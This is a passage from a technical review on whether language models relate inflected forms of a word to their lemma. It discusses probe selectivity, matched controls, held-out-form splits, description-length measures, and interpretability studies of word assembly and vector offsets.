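Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on standard image collections. They estimated which training labels the networks had memorised, then inspected those examples and found outliers, mislabelled images, and correctly labelled but unusual images. Removing the memorised examples from training lowered accuracy significantly. They also found many cases where removing one memorised training image made the network much worse at one particular test image, without significantly affecting the rest. The two images usually looked alike, as the theory predicts.

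Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, extended the test to text. On three classification tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. They also measured how unusual the memorised examples were, which Feldman and Zhang had judged only by eye. In film reviews, positive phrases made up 35.8% of the phrases in the most memorised negative reviews, compared with 23.2% in negative reviews overall. These tasks had at most ten classes, so the rare cases were unusual members of common classes, whereas in lemma prediction the classes themselves are rare.

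The theory doesn't imply that every memorised example is useful. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that learners probably memorise all the examples in the tail, including mislabelled ones that don't help with any test example. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

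Memorised items can also support generalisation to new combinations, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025). For example, a model could recognise "epochs" as a form of "epoch" by combining the memorised word "epoch" with a general rule for plurals.

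## Tests that separate missing structure from an artefact

Near-zero lemma selectivity can mean that a model doesn't relate the forms of a lemma, or it can result from too few new forms, too few examples or an easy control task. No single test rules out all three artefacts, so it makes sense to run several, starting with the one that needs only the predictions of already trained probes. The later tests need new splits, new control labels or a different measure.

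### Report the groups separately

For each test token, a researcher can record whether its form and its lemma occurred in training, and how many training examples the lemma had. They can then report accuracy separately for known forms, new forms of known lemmas, and new lemmas. Only accuracy on new forms of known lemmas shows whether the probe can assign a lemma to a form that was absent from training.

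Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, used a two-way version of this split. They trained linear probes to read grammatical features such as gender, case and number from multilingual BERT, then compared scores on words that had occurred in training with scores on words that had not. A probe that relies on the vectors should do about equally well on both groups. Some of the Hebrew and Turkish probes did better on new words. The advantage for known words was largest in Spanish and Afrikaans, the two languages with the most training tokens.

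Dividing the test words into seen and unseen is enough for grammatical features, because nearly all of the features occur in the training text. For lemmas, the unseen words need to be divided again, into new forms of lemmas that were in the training text and words whose lemmas are also new. No probe can predict a lemma that was missing from its training text, so averaging the two groups would make the probe seem to generalise worse than it does.

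The middle group is often too small to measure a probe's accuracy precisely. In Li and Subramani's English lemma test, it has at most 55 words. If a probe got half of them right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 37% to 63%.

A confidence interval for selectivity should account for both probes being tested on the same tokens. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, only the lemma probe is right on 60 and only the control probe is right on 40. Selectivity is 0.02, and its 95% interval is about ±0.02. If the two accuracies were 0.85 and 0.83, treating them as independent would give about ±0.03. Both intervals are too narrow if many of the tokens are repetitions of the same few words, so resampling whole lemmas is safer than resampling single tokens. The random control labels also add variation, which a researcher can measure by drawing the labels several times.

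Reporting accuracy by the number of training examples per lemma (for instance one, two to four, five to nineteen, and twenty or more) shows whether errors concentrate in rare lemmas. But rare words also tend to be longer and are more often split into subword tokens, so this breakdown can't establish that rarity itself causes the errors.

Researchers should also report which words are missing from the test set. Li and Subramani stratified their data, which usually means giving every class the same share of the training and test sets. A lemma with only one token can't be split between the two. If they stratified by lemma and dropped the lemmas they couldn't split, that would explain why their test sets seem to contain so few rare words.

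### Hold out word forms

A held-out-form split puts every test token in the middle group, new forms of known lemmas. For each lemma with several forms, the researcher keeps all tokens of one form out of training. A probe might train on "walk" and "walks" and then be tested on the lemma of "walked". Because every test form is new, the selectivity ceiling rises from a few points to 100. The control probe was not trained on "walked" either and can do no better than guessing, so selectivity almost equals accuracy on the real task.

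The English treebank has enough words for this, with up to 3,872 forms available to hold out, though many of them occur only once.

Studies of how models generate inflected forms have used a related split. The models receive a lemma and a grammatical category, such as "walk" and past tense, and have to produce "walked". With a random split, most test lemmas also occur in training with other categories. *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection* (Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty, 2022) instead put all the forms of a lemma on the same side of the split, and average accuracy fell by 30 points.

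Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, found that the split itself caused part of this fall. Its training sets had about 29% fewer lemmas than those of the random split, but only 3.5% fewer items. Models trained on the new split therefore had fewer lemmas to learn from as well as a harder test.

To avoid this, Payne and Kodner used a single training set for each language and a test set in which exactly half the items had lemmas from training. Over 36 languages and three models, average accuracy was 92.2% on known lemmas and 80.9% on new ones, a drop of 11 points. Payne and Kodner estimate that the missing lemmas added 2.5 points to the drop on average, and 4.9 points for the model most affected, so they explain only a little of the difference between 30 points and 11. Goldman and colleagues had also included many languages with very small datasets. Their median was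 141 training lemmas, compared with 1,015 in the later study.

A lemma probe needs the opposite split, with forms held out and lemmas kept. If 40 of the 60 tokens of "walk" are "walked", holding that form out leaves the probe with 20 examples. Comparing this probe with one trained on a random split would confuse the effect of the new form with that of having fewer examples. The solution is again to train one probe and test it twice, on new sentences containing "walk" and "walks" and on sentences containing "walked". Lemmas with only one form should stay in training so that the number of candidate lemmas doesn't change.

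How the researcher chooses the held-out forms also matters. *Morphological Inflection* (Kodner, Payne and colleagues, 2023) classifies test items by whether the lemma and the grammatical category each occurred in training. If a researcher holds out a random form of each lemma, "jumped" may remain in training when "walked" does not, so the probe still has examples of the past tense. If the researcher holds out every past-tense form, the probe must recognise "walk" in a category that was absent from training. Payne and Kodner report that when earlier studies tested models on generating forms in unseen categories, the gap in accuracy ranged from 32% to 79%. The effect may be smaller for a lemma probe, which doesn't have to generate anything, but results from the two kinds of split should not be averaged together.

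Low accuracy on held-out forms does not prove that the model fails to relate them. A ridge regression probe can predict a frequent lemma instead of a rare one even if the rare lemma's forms have very similar vectors. The probe may also label "walked" as "jump", because it learned "jump" partly from "jumped" and the vectors for "walked" and "jumped" both encode the past tense. To check for this, a researcher can count how often the wrong answer is a lemma that had a training form with the same inflection. High accuracy also needs a check, because the probe could be using shared spelling, such as the four letters common to "walk" and "walked".

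### Match the control to real lemmas

In the original control, the random classes differ from real lemmas in size and frequency. A matched control keeps the sizes and frequencies of real lemmas but fills each class with unrelated forms.

A simple way to build one is to sort the word forms into cells, where each cell contains forms with the same inflection and a similar frequency, and then shuffle the lemma labels within each cell:

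| Class | Forms in the real task | Forms in the matched control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| walk | walk, walks, walked | walk, jumps, opened |
| jump | jump, jumps, jumped | jump, opens, walked |
| open | open, opens, opened | open, walks, jumped |

After the shuffle, each class still has a base form, a form in -s and a past tense, and about as many tokens as before. The shuffle removes only the relation between the forms. If the lemma probe does better than this control on known forms, class size and label frequency can't be the reason. The researcher should reject any shuffle that puts two forms of one lemma back together, and repeat the procedure with several shuffles.

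Shapiro and colleagues matched part of this structure. They drew each feature in the control labels at its rate in the training data, with a minimum of 0.1% so that rare features would not disappear. But they drew the features independently, so a control word could be singular and plural at once. Matching each label's frequency therefore doesn't guarantee that labels combine as they do in the real task.

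A study on a different subject shows how much the choice of shuffle matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had language models reason step by step and saved the vector at every position in the reasoning. They copied each vector into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the vector.

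The probe could have predicted the outcome fairly well from position alone, because vectors from early positions produce the right answer more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two controls to check for this. One gives all vectors at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes the link between a particular vector and its outcome.

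They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over 25 tasks:

| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Llama's selectivity is 0.221 against the first control and 0.284 against the second, shuffled control. The first control is easier because a probe can predict the label from the position alone, whereas in the shuffled control the position gives only that position's success rate. On one task about causes, Qwen's selectivity is −0.021 with the first control and 0.042 with the second, so even the sign depends on the control.

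The study uses binary labels and doesn't involve lemmas, but the same principle applies. The control keeps whatever might explain the result without the structure in question and shuffles the rest. For lemmas, this means keeping inflection and frequency fixed while breaking up the groups.

Matching can fail for very frequent lemmas, which may have no partner with a similar number of tokens. It can't help with the Chinese data, where nearly every lemma has only one form. Forms such as "saw" need to be excluded because they belong to two lemmas, and a shuffled label can't reflect that. The matched control also doesn't remove the ceiling that an ordinary random split creates, so it works best with held-out forms.

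### Separate spelling and context from the lemma

A classifier given only letters could label "walked" correctly after training on "walk". If the model's vectors contain the spelling of a word, a probe could do the same, and its success on held-out forms would not show whether the model treats the two words as related.

Irregular forms remove the spelling shortcut. "Went" has no letters in common with "go", so a probe that trained on "go", "goes" and "going" and then labels "went" as "go" must be using something other than spelling. Training a letters-only classifier on the same split helps confirm that it fails on the irregular forms. Forms such as "took" and "mice" remove only part of the shortcut, since they keep some letters of "take" and "mouse".

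English has very few words with forms as unlike as "go" and "went". A thousand sentences containing "went" still test only one pair. If a probe succeeds on six pairs out of ten, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 31% to 83%. These words are also among the most frequent in the language, so a model that relates their forms might not do the same for rarer words.

Similar meaning is another possible explanation, because "went" is close in meaning to "travelled" as well as to "go". If "go" ranks above "travel", "move" and other verbs of similar meaning and frequency, the vectors must carry more than a general sense of motion.

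The opposite check uses words that look related but are not, such as "corn" and "corner" or "bus" and "busy". A researcher can give each pair a shared label and hold out one member, as with real lemmas. If the probe does as well on these pairs as on "walk" and "walked", spelling alone can explain both results. A tokeniser that splits "walked" into "walk" and "ed" complicates the comparison, because the model then receives the token "walk" for both words. Restricting the test to words that the tokeniser keeps whole avoids this problem but removes many rare words.

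Words with two lemmas test whether the vector reflects the word's meaning in its sentence. If 90% of the tokens of "saw" belong to "see", a probe that always predicts "see" is 90% accurate. The test therefore needs equal numbers of tokens from each lemma, so that a probe that ignores context is only 50% accurate. In an embedding layer without position information, no probe can do better than that on a whole word, so any improvement in later layers must come from context.

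"Saw" is a noun under one lemma and usually a verb under the other, so the probe may only be detecting the part of speech. "Axes" (from "axe" or "axis") and "bases" (from "base" or "basis") are better test words because they are plural nouns under either lemma. Li and Subramani acknowledge a similar ambiguity in inflection, where an English infinitive and a present-tense verb often look the same, and say they did not examine such cases.

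### Equalise the classes

Lemma and inflection tasks differ in both the number of classes and how rare those classes are. A researcher can separate these two effects by giving every lemma the same number of training examples.

In 2018, Conneau and colleagues balanced the classes in a word-identity task for sentence vectors. They chose 1,000 words of medium frequency and collected the same number of sentences for each, with exactly one of the words in every sentence. The probe had to name the word. There are still many classes, but none is rare, and the probe can't score well by guessing the most common one.

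A lemma study could extend this into a grid that varies both the number of candidate lemmas (for instance 10, 100 and 1,000) and the number of training examples per lemma (4, 20 and 100). If accuracy hardly changes with the number of candidates but falls sharply when examples are few, label sparsity is the problem.

The English treebank is too small for most of this grid. If its counts followed Zipf's law exactly, only about 200 lemmas would have 20 or more training tokens, and the thousandth most frequent lemma would have about four. The researcher would need a larger corpus, probably with automatic lemma annotation. Balanced samples also leave out the rare lemmas that raised the question. Removing most examples of frequent lemmas is a partial remedy. If accuracy on "house" with one example is as low as on naturally rare lemmas, the shortage of examples explains the errors. If accuracy on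 "house" stays high, rare words must differ in some other way.

The amount of training data affects selectivity as well as accuracy. Shapiro and colleagues trained each probe on 800 sentences, but sentence lengths differ, so the number of tokens ranged from about 8,000 in Turkish to 24,000 in Spanish. The highest selectivity in each language was 0.38 for Spanish and 0.34 for Afrikaans, the two largest sets, and between 0.46 and 0.69 for the other five. They recommend controlling for the number of tokens instead of sentences. The languages and their features also differ, so training size may not be the whole reason for the gap.

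Reducing the lemma task to eight lemmas still does not make it equivalent to the inflection task, because eight English lemmas have about twelve word forms between them, while eight inflection classes cover all 11,720 forms. A probe can easily memorise random labels for twelve forms.

A researcher could give lemmas the same control as inflection by sorting all 7,848 lemmas at random into eight bins and training the probe to predict the bin. "Walk" and "walked" would always share a bin because they have the same lemma. In the control, each word form would be assigned to one of the eight bins at random, regardless of its lemma, as in the control for inflection. Both properties would then have the same number of classes and equally difficult controls, and no rare lemma would have to be dropped.

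We should expect lower selectivity for the bins than for inflection, even from a model that relates word forms perfectly. The probe has to learn an arbitrary bin for each lemma, and with only one and a half forms per lemma, this is nearly as much to memorise as the control. The eight ordinary classes of inflection are not arbitrary in this way, so any remaining difference in selectivity between the two tasks would show how much of the bin task is arbitrary in the language.

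### Rescale selectivity by the control's error

A gain of two points means more if the control probe was 97% accurate than if it was 50% accurate, because there was less room for improvement. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used a measure that takes this into account. They trained probes to predict the coordinates and populations of cities and countries from language-model vectors, shuffled the true values to make a control, and averaged the control over ten shuffles. Their measure is the share of the control's error that the real probe avoids:

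1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task).

It is 1 if the real probe makes no errors and 0 if it does no better than the control. Liétard and colleagues used it only for predicting numbers and kept ordinary selectivity for classification. But it works with classification errors too, and then equals selectivity divided by the control's error rate. These are the results for linear probes on English, calculated from Li and Subramani's tables:

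| Vectors and task | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base, halfway, lemma | 0.665 | 0.531 | 0.134 | 0.29 |
| BERT-Base, halfway, inflection | 0.977 | 0.421 | 0.556 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-6.9B, embeddings, lemma | 0.980 | 0.982 | −0.002 | −0.11 |
| Pythia-6.9B, one quarter, lemma | 0.928 | 0.811 | 0.117 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-6.9B, last layer, lemma | 0.772 | 0.631 | 0.141 | 0.38 |

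On BERT-Base, the lemma probe avoids 29% of the control's errors and the inflection probe avoids 96%. This gap is still large, so the room for improvement over the control doesn't fully explain the difference between the two properties. For Pythia, selectivity rises slightly from a quarter of the way through the model to the last layer, but the rescaled value falls from 0.62 to 0.38.

The rescaled score is unreliable when the control is nearly perfect. On Pythia's embeddings, a score of −0.11 comes from a difference of about six words. A bad control can also raise the score. When Liétard and colleagues predicted the populations of countries with a linear probe, GPT-2 had the best rescaled score of the language models (0.372, against 0.116 for BERT) even though its error on the real task was the largest, because its error on the control was larger still.

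The split also limits the rescaled value. In the earlier example of 100 tokens, no probe can avoid errors on the 6 new lemmas, so the perfect probe's selectivity of 6 points is only half the control's error of 12. Dividing selectivity by 1 − c − K instead, where c is the share of new lemmas and K is control accuracy, gives this probe a value of 1.

### Measure description length and added information

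Accuracy records only the end of training, when most word forms are already familiar. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how compactly a probe can describe the labels. One version works like sending a message:

1. A sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels.
2. The sender transmits the labels of a first block of examples without any compression, which costs log₂ K bits per label when there are K classes.
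3. Both train the same probe on this block.
4. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived.

The description length is the total number of bits. If the vectors make the labels easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few blocks, so the total is small.

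An uncompressed label takes 3 bits with eight classes and 12.9 bits with 7,848, so the lengths for inflection and lemmas can't be compared directly. Dividing each by its uncompressed length helps with the difference in scale, but lemmas are better compared with a matched control that has the same classes at the same frequencies.

Description length partly avoids the selectivity ceiling, because the probe must encode each word form's label once before it has seen that form. In the English treebank, 3,872 of these first appearances are new forms of known lemmas. A probe that relates "walked" to "walk" can encode the label of the first "walked" in few bits, whereas an unrelated form in the matched control takes about 12.9 bits or more. If the probe is retrained often enough, perfect generalisation could save around 50,000 bits. That is 7% of the 709,000 bits for the whole treebank's uncompressed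 labels, but a much larger share of what remains after compression.

The method needs a probe that outputs probabilities, so ridge regression is unsuitable. It also penalises overconfidence. If the probe gives the right lemma a probability of one in a billion, that single label adds about 30 bits to the total, and rare lemmas can easily produce such errors. The result depends on the order of the examples and the size of the blocks, so it should be computed over several random orders.

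In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure what a vector adds to a baseline, the information the researcher already has. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the vector. The reduction in cross-entropy from the first probe to the second measures how much information the vector adds that this kind of probe can use.

For lemmas, the result depends almost entirely on the baseline. If the baseline is the identity of the word form, the vector can add information about known forms only when they have more than one possible lemma, as "saw" and "axes" do. If 1% of tokens had two equally likely lemmas, a vector that resolved all of them would add 0.01 bits per token on average. The test is therefore useful mainly on a set of ambiguous words.

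Word identity is useless as a baseline on held-out forms, because the probe has no training labels for them. The researcher could use the word's letters as the baseline instead. If the vector still adds information beyond the letters, the model relates the forms through more than their spelling.

Neither measure requires choosing the probe with the highest selectivity, a practice Pimentel and colleagues reject. For a held-out-form test, it makes sense to choose the probe that does best on a separate validation set of held-out forms.

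### From results to readings

The tests become informative in combination. These are the patterns that matter most for a lemma probe:

| Pattern of results | Reading it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly every lemma in the data has one form | The data can't show whether the model relates word forms |
| Known forms: low accuracy on both lemmas and the control | The probe can't identify the word from the vector, perhaps because it receives only the last piece |
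| Held-out forms: high accuracy, including irregular forms that a letters-only classifier gets wrong | The vectors relate the forms of a lemma, and near-zero selectivity on a random split was a ceiling effect |
| Held-out forms: high accuracy on regular forms only, with the letters-only classifier doing as well | Shared spelling is enough to explain the result |
| Held-out forms: accuracy is high for lemmas with many examples and falls when the researcher removes most of them | Label sparsity causes the errors |
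| Known forms: lemmas easier than the matched control; held-out forms: near chance | Related forms have somewhat similar vectors, but the probe can't extend a lemma to a new form |
| Known forms: high accuracy on both tasks; held-out forms: near chance, even with many balanced examples and cross-entropy training | The probe finds no usable relation between forms at this layer, which is the best evidence here for missing structure |

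An invented dataset shows how to use the table. A researcher trains a lemma probe on a random split of an invented language with many irregular forms. The test text has 2,000 tokens:

| Group | Tokens | Correct on lemma task | Correct on control task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known forms | 1,900 | 1,843 | 1,862 |
| New forms of known lemmas | 60 | 39 | 0 |
| New lemmas | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,882 (94.1%) | 1,862 (93.1%) |

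The probe's selectivity is one percentage point, but the maximum possible is only three because new forms make up 3% of the test. The probe got 65% of these new forms right (95% interval 52% to 76%), which is evidence against the usual interpretation that it merely memorised the words. On known forms, it got 19 fewer tokens right than the control, but removing words with two possible lemmas eliminates this deficit.

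The 60 new forms fall into three groups of 20, according to how many training examples their lemma has. The probe labels 5 forms correctly when the lemma has one example, 15 when it has two to four, and 19 when it has five or more. The researcher then cuts the lemmas with five or more examples to one each and retrains the probe. Accuracy on their new forms falls from 95% to 30%, close to the 25% for lemmas that had only one example to begin with. Most of the errors on rare lemmas therefore come from label sparsity.

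Sixty forms are too few to test spelling, so the researcher holds out one form from each of 500 lemmas that keep at least five training examples. All are single pieces in the model's tokeniser, and each appears once in the test. Of these forms, 460 are regular and 40 have no letters in common with the other forms of their lemma:

| Held-out forms | Lemma probe | Letters-only classifier | Matched control |
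| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 460 regular | 391 (85%) | 400 (87%) | 1 |
| 40 irregular | 22 (55%) | 2 (5%) | 0 |

The irregular forms show that this model relates the forms of its lemmas, and that the selectivity of one point came from the split. The probe gets 55% of them right (95% interval: 40% to 69%), far more than spelling can explain, and a check against verbs of similar meaning supports the same conclusion. The regular forms alone would support only the spelling explanation, because the letters-only classifier does slightly better than the probe on them.

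The same one-point selectivity would have meant something else if the probe had labelled only 6 of the 500 held-out forms correctly, while still getting 96% of known forms right in the same run. Rarity would be an unlikely explanation, since each lemma had at least five examples. If balanced classes and cross-entropy training didn't raise the number of correct labels either, the researcher would have good reason to say that this layer stores the words as separate items, as far as such a probe can detect.

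## Other evidence on how models relate forms of a word

Most difficulties with lemma probes arise because the probe must choose among thousands of classes. Other experiments avoid that choice by comparing vectors directly, adding and subtracting them, or changing them while the model runs. These experiments provide good evidence that models encode which word they are processing, mixed evidence that models link "walked" with "walk", and very little evidence that models use this link.

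### Assembling words from pieces

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that Llama-2-7B's tokeniser keeps whole, such as "cats", and split them artificially, for instance into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the vector of the last piece with the embedding of every token in the model's vocabulary, and counted the word as recovered if the closest embedding was that of the whole word. The recovery rate peaked at more than 80% around layer 15 of 32, and 93.2% of the words were recoverable from at least one layer. When a typo caused the split, the peak was about 40%.

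Words that the tokeniser always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a new prompt and lets the model continue the text. They used a prompt designed to make the model repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the correct word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's internal lexicon, but the model may also represent a word without being able to spell it out from a single vector.

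These results help explain why a lemma probe that receives only the last piece can do badly at the embedding layer and well a few layers later. They show that the vector identifies the word form, but not whether the vector for "cats" is related to the vector for "cat".

Another experiment fits the idea that models store word forms separately. Kaplan and colleagues split suffixed words at the suffix, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and looked for layers whose feedforward network, which processes each position on its own, added a vector close to the embedding of the whole word. This happened in about 5% of layers. Removing these additions reduced recovery from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. They interpret this as the model retrieving a stored word.

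The test is partly circular, because they removed the additions that moved the vector towards the word and then measured whether it was still close to the word. A second test avoids this problem. When they split country names and asked the model for the capitals, accuracy was 88%. It fell to 74% when they removed additions at random and to 41% when they removed those that matched the country's name. So the model needs these additions to answer questions about the country. But country names are a poor test of whether the model stores "eating" separately from "eat".

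Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the assembly of words from their pieces to particular components. They measured the cosine similarity between the vector of a split word's last piece and the vector of the same word left whole, two layers before the end of the model. In Llama-2-7B, "poor" split into "po" and "or" scores 0.91, and "error" split into "err" and "or" scores 0.48. The last piece is the same, so any difference must come from the first. They then copied the output of the attention heads in the model's second layer from the run with "poor" into the run with "error". Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the two runs.

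As a baseline, Busigin and Pinter copied the same component between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is no word to assemble. On a measure that suits both cases, this closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words. When two words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feedforward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the feedforward network combines it with the last one. They found this pattern in twelve models, although the number of layers involved varied from one to ten.

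They argue against a stored lexicon because scaling the feedforward output up or down changes the similarity smoothly. This argument is weak, because if the network did look up a stored vector, scaling that vector would probably also have a gradual effect.

One of their examples is more relevant to lemmas. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7B predicts sensible continuations such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word such as "draft" or "diet". A model that built "advanced" from its lemma and a past-tense ending should handle the second split better. But a lone "d" is an unusually ambiguous ending, and the 85% recovery rate for words such as "eat" plus "ing" shows that splitting at the suffix often works.

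### Copying whole words

Language models often repeat words from earlier in a text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked whether models copy a word such as "waxwing" piece by piece or as a unit. In each of four models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B), they took the output of one attention head just before the model would repeat a name, and inserted it into a prompt in which the name had not occurred. If this raised the probability of the name's second piece, the head was probably carrying information about more than the next piece.

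Feucht and colleagues ran the same test on random sequences of pieces as a baseline. In all four models, the largest effects were at least three times smaller for random sequences than for real names. So some heads seem to copy meaningful units, which the paper calls concepts, rather than just any run of pieces. Other heads copy one piece at a time.

They then disabled each group of heads in turn and gave the model lists of ten words to copy or convert. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. Without the heads that copy single pieces, the model failed to copy nonsense but could still copy English words. The results for Pythia were less clear.

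This is good evidence that models handle words as units with meanings. But a model could copy "walked" as a unit whether or not it relates the word to "walk", and the tests mostly used names of people and other entities, which have few inflected forms. A paraphrase by Llama-2-7B is more relevant. With 32 of the heads that copy single pieces disabled, the model reworded a sentence it was supposed to repeat, but kept "comments", "caught" and "borrowing" in their original forms. If the concept heads carried only lemmas, the model would have had to get the inflections from elsewhere, perhaps from the sentence's grammar. Counting how often a model replaces a word with another form of the same lemma would show whether the heads carry lemma and inflection together.

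### Adding an offset to the base form

A more direct test of the link between forms is to build one from another. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, used a database of word forms to find pairs such as "walk" and "walked" in a model's vocabulary. For each inflection, they calculated the average difference between the embeddings:

offset(past) = average of [embedding of past form − embedding of base form].

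They added this offset to the embedding of a base form and used Patchscopes to see which word the model produced. They counted it as a success if, for example, "walk" plus the past-tense offset gave "walked".

The itemised model described earlier, in which every word form has its own vector at right angles to all the others, would fail this test. With 600 verbs, the average offset would be only about 0.06 long, while each word's vector has length 1, so adding it to "walk" would give a vector nearly identical to "walk". In a fully systematic model, adding the offset would give exactly "walked".

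These are the success rates for Llama-3-8B, in per cent. "Early layers" means that the model first processed the combined vector on its own, and that the vector from at least one of the first ten layers gave the right word:

| Change to the base form | Whole words: embedding | Whole words: early layers | Split words: embedding | Split words: early layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plural noun | 92 | 96 | 30 | 56 |
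| Third-person singular verb | 90 | 91 | 64 | 82 |
| Past tense | 71 | 81 | 9 | 29 |
| Form in -ing | 83 | 93 | 17 | 34 |
| Comparative adjective | 40 | 83 | 3 | 36 |
| Capital letter | 80 | 89 | 72 | 85 |
| Derived word, such as "walkable" | 31 | 45 | 0 | 3 |

For words that the tokeniser keeps whole, the results are far from what an itemised model would give. The same words supplied the offsets, which makes the test somewhat easier, but one verb among 600 has very little influence on an average. (The overlap matters for rare patterns. Both whole words ending in -ic passed, but the offset came from just those two words, and it worked for only 4% of about 400 split words.)

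The split words are the stricter test, because they contributed nothing to the offsets and the model never received them as single vectors in training. More than half of the plurals pass in the early layers, but only 29% of the past tenses do. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B do even worse on these past tenses, at 15% and 24%. Having to write out a split word in several pieces can't be the main obstacle, since capitalised words pass 72% of the time at the embedding layer. The past tenses may do worse because many of their base forms are mostly nouns. The embedding of "table", for example, may contain little about its use as a verb, which the model would need to produce "tabled".

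The success with capital letters is also a reason for caution about the other results. Capitalising a word changes only its spelling, so an offset can work without encoding any grammar. The past-tense offset might likewise encode just the addition of "-ed". Reif and colleagues don't report irregular verbs separately, so their results can't rule this out.

In other languages, the results depend heavily on the part of speech. Reif and colleagues used ALLaM-7B for Arabic and EuroLLM-9B for German, Russian and Spanish. These are the success rates at the embedding layer, again in per cent, with the figure for whole words first and split words second:

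| Language | Nouns | Adjectives | Verbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 89 / 35 | 56 / 4 | 76 / 16 |
| Spanish | 76 / 46 | 79 / 60 | 67 / 35 |
| German | – | 21 / 7 | 82 / 36 |
| Russian | 63 / 21 | 100 / 89 | 83 / 30 |
| Arabic | 77 / 14 | 69 / 23 | 41 / 14 |

Languages with rich inflection can still have regular offsets. Spanish scores higher than English on split words in all three columns, though the two were tested on different models. Arabic verbs, which often change vowels inside the word, have some of the lowest scores. The Russian verb figures come from only 16 words, so they are weak evidence.

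Models may also learn how the forms of rare words are related later in training. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) finds that the broad arrangement of embeddings by meaning and grammar appears early, and that later training mostly refines the relations between forms of rare words. The method could not separate the effect of frequency from some of the other factors, so the finding doesn't establish that lack of exposure causes the delay.

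Reif and colleagues also report a trend that supports part of the memorisation reading. Offsets work best in models with small English vocabularies of 8,000 to 10,000 words, such as Llama-2 and Mistral, and less well in models with about 40,000, such as Gemma-2-9B. They conclude that a larger vocabulary leads a model to memorise inflected forms individually. A model with a separate entry for "walked" can learn its vector directly, whereas a model that receives the word in pieces has to combine them. However, larger vocabularies also contain rarer words, so the models were not tested on the same forms. Reif and colleagues add that the trend applies only to the embeddings, and that models with large vocabularies may still represent how the forms are related.

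Earlier research found that offsets work unevenly. *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment* (2019) calculated offsets from a random sample of verbs and tested them on the rest, which avoids the overlap in the test on whole words. A simple offset generally predicted the inflected form better than a trained network did, but the offsets for ELMo and BERT varied considerably between runs. *Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (2021) reports that German speakers use individual inflected forms in such particular ways that a model based on word2vec, an older kind of word vector, had great difficulty with forms it had not seen. "Walked" may therefore differ from "walk" in more than tense, because the two words occur in different kinds of sentence.

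### Changing the lemma and keeping the inflection

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested equations such as

coding − code + dance = dancing

on vectors from inside Llama-2-7B. The left side can also be written as coding + (dance − code). In that order, it replaces the lemma of "coding" and leaves the inflection alone, as a lemma intervention should. They counted an equation as correct if "dancing" was the closest word to the result among all the words in that task. This is a much shorter list than a lemma probe has to deal with.

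The arithmetic works poorly on the unfiltered vectors, so Feucht and colleagues built two filters from the attention heads found in the copying experiments. An attention head multiplies a vector by fixed matrices before passing it on, so these matrices determine which information the head can copy. The researchers summed the matrices of 80 concept heads to make a filter for meaning, and those of 80 heads that copy single pieces to make a filter for written form. The meaning filter raised accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing from 47% to 80%.

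Results for inflected forms are less uniform. Noun plurals work with either filter, but verb forms such as "searches" work only with the filter for written form. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the ending on "searches" has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning. For comparatives and superlatives, neither filter does better than the sum of all the model's heads. Results are also weaker for -ing forms, where the closest word is often one already in the equation.

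An itemised model would produce the same error, because coding − code + dance would be equally close to "coding" and "dance" and have nothing in common with "dancing". A systematic model can also produce the error if its vectors contain a lot of other information, and the improvement from filtering suggests that they do.

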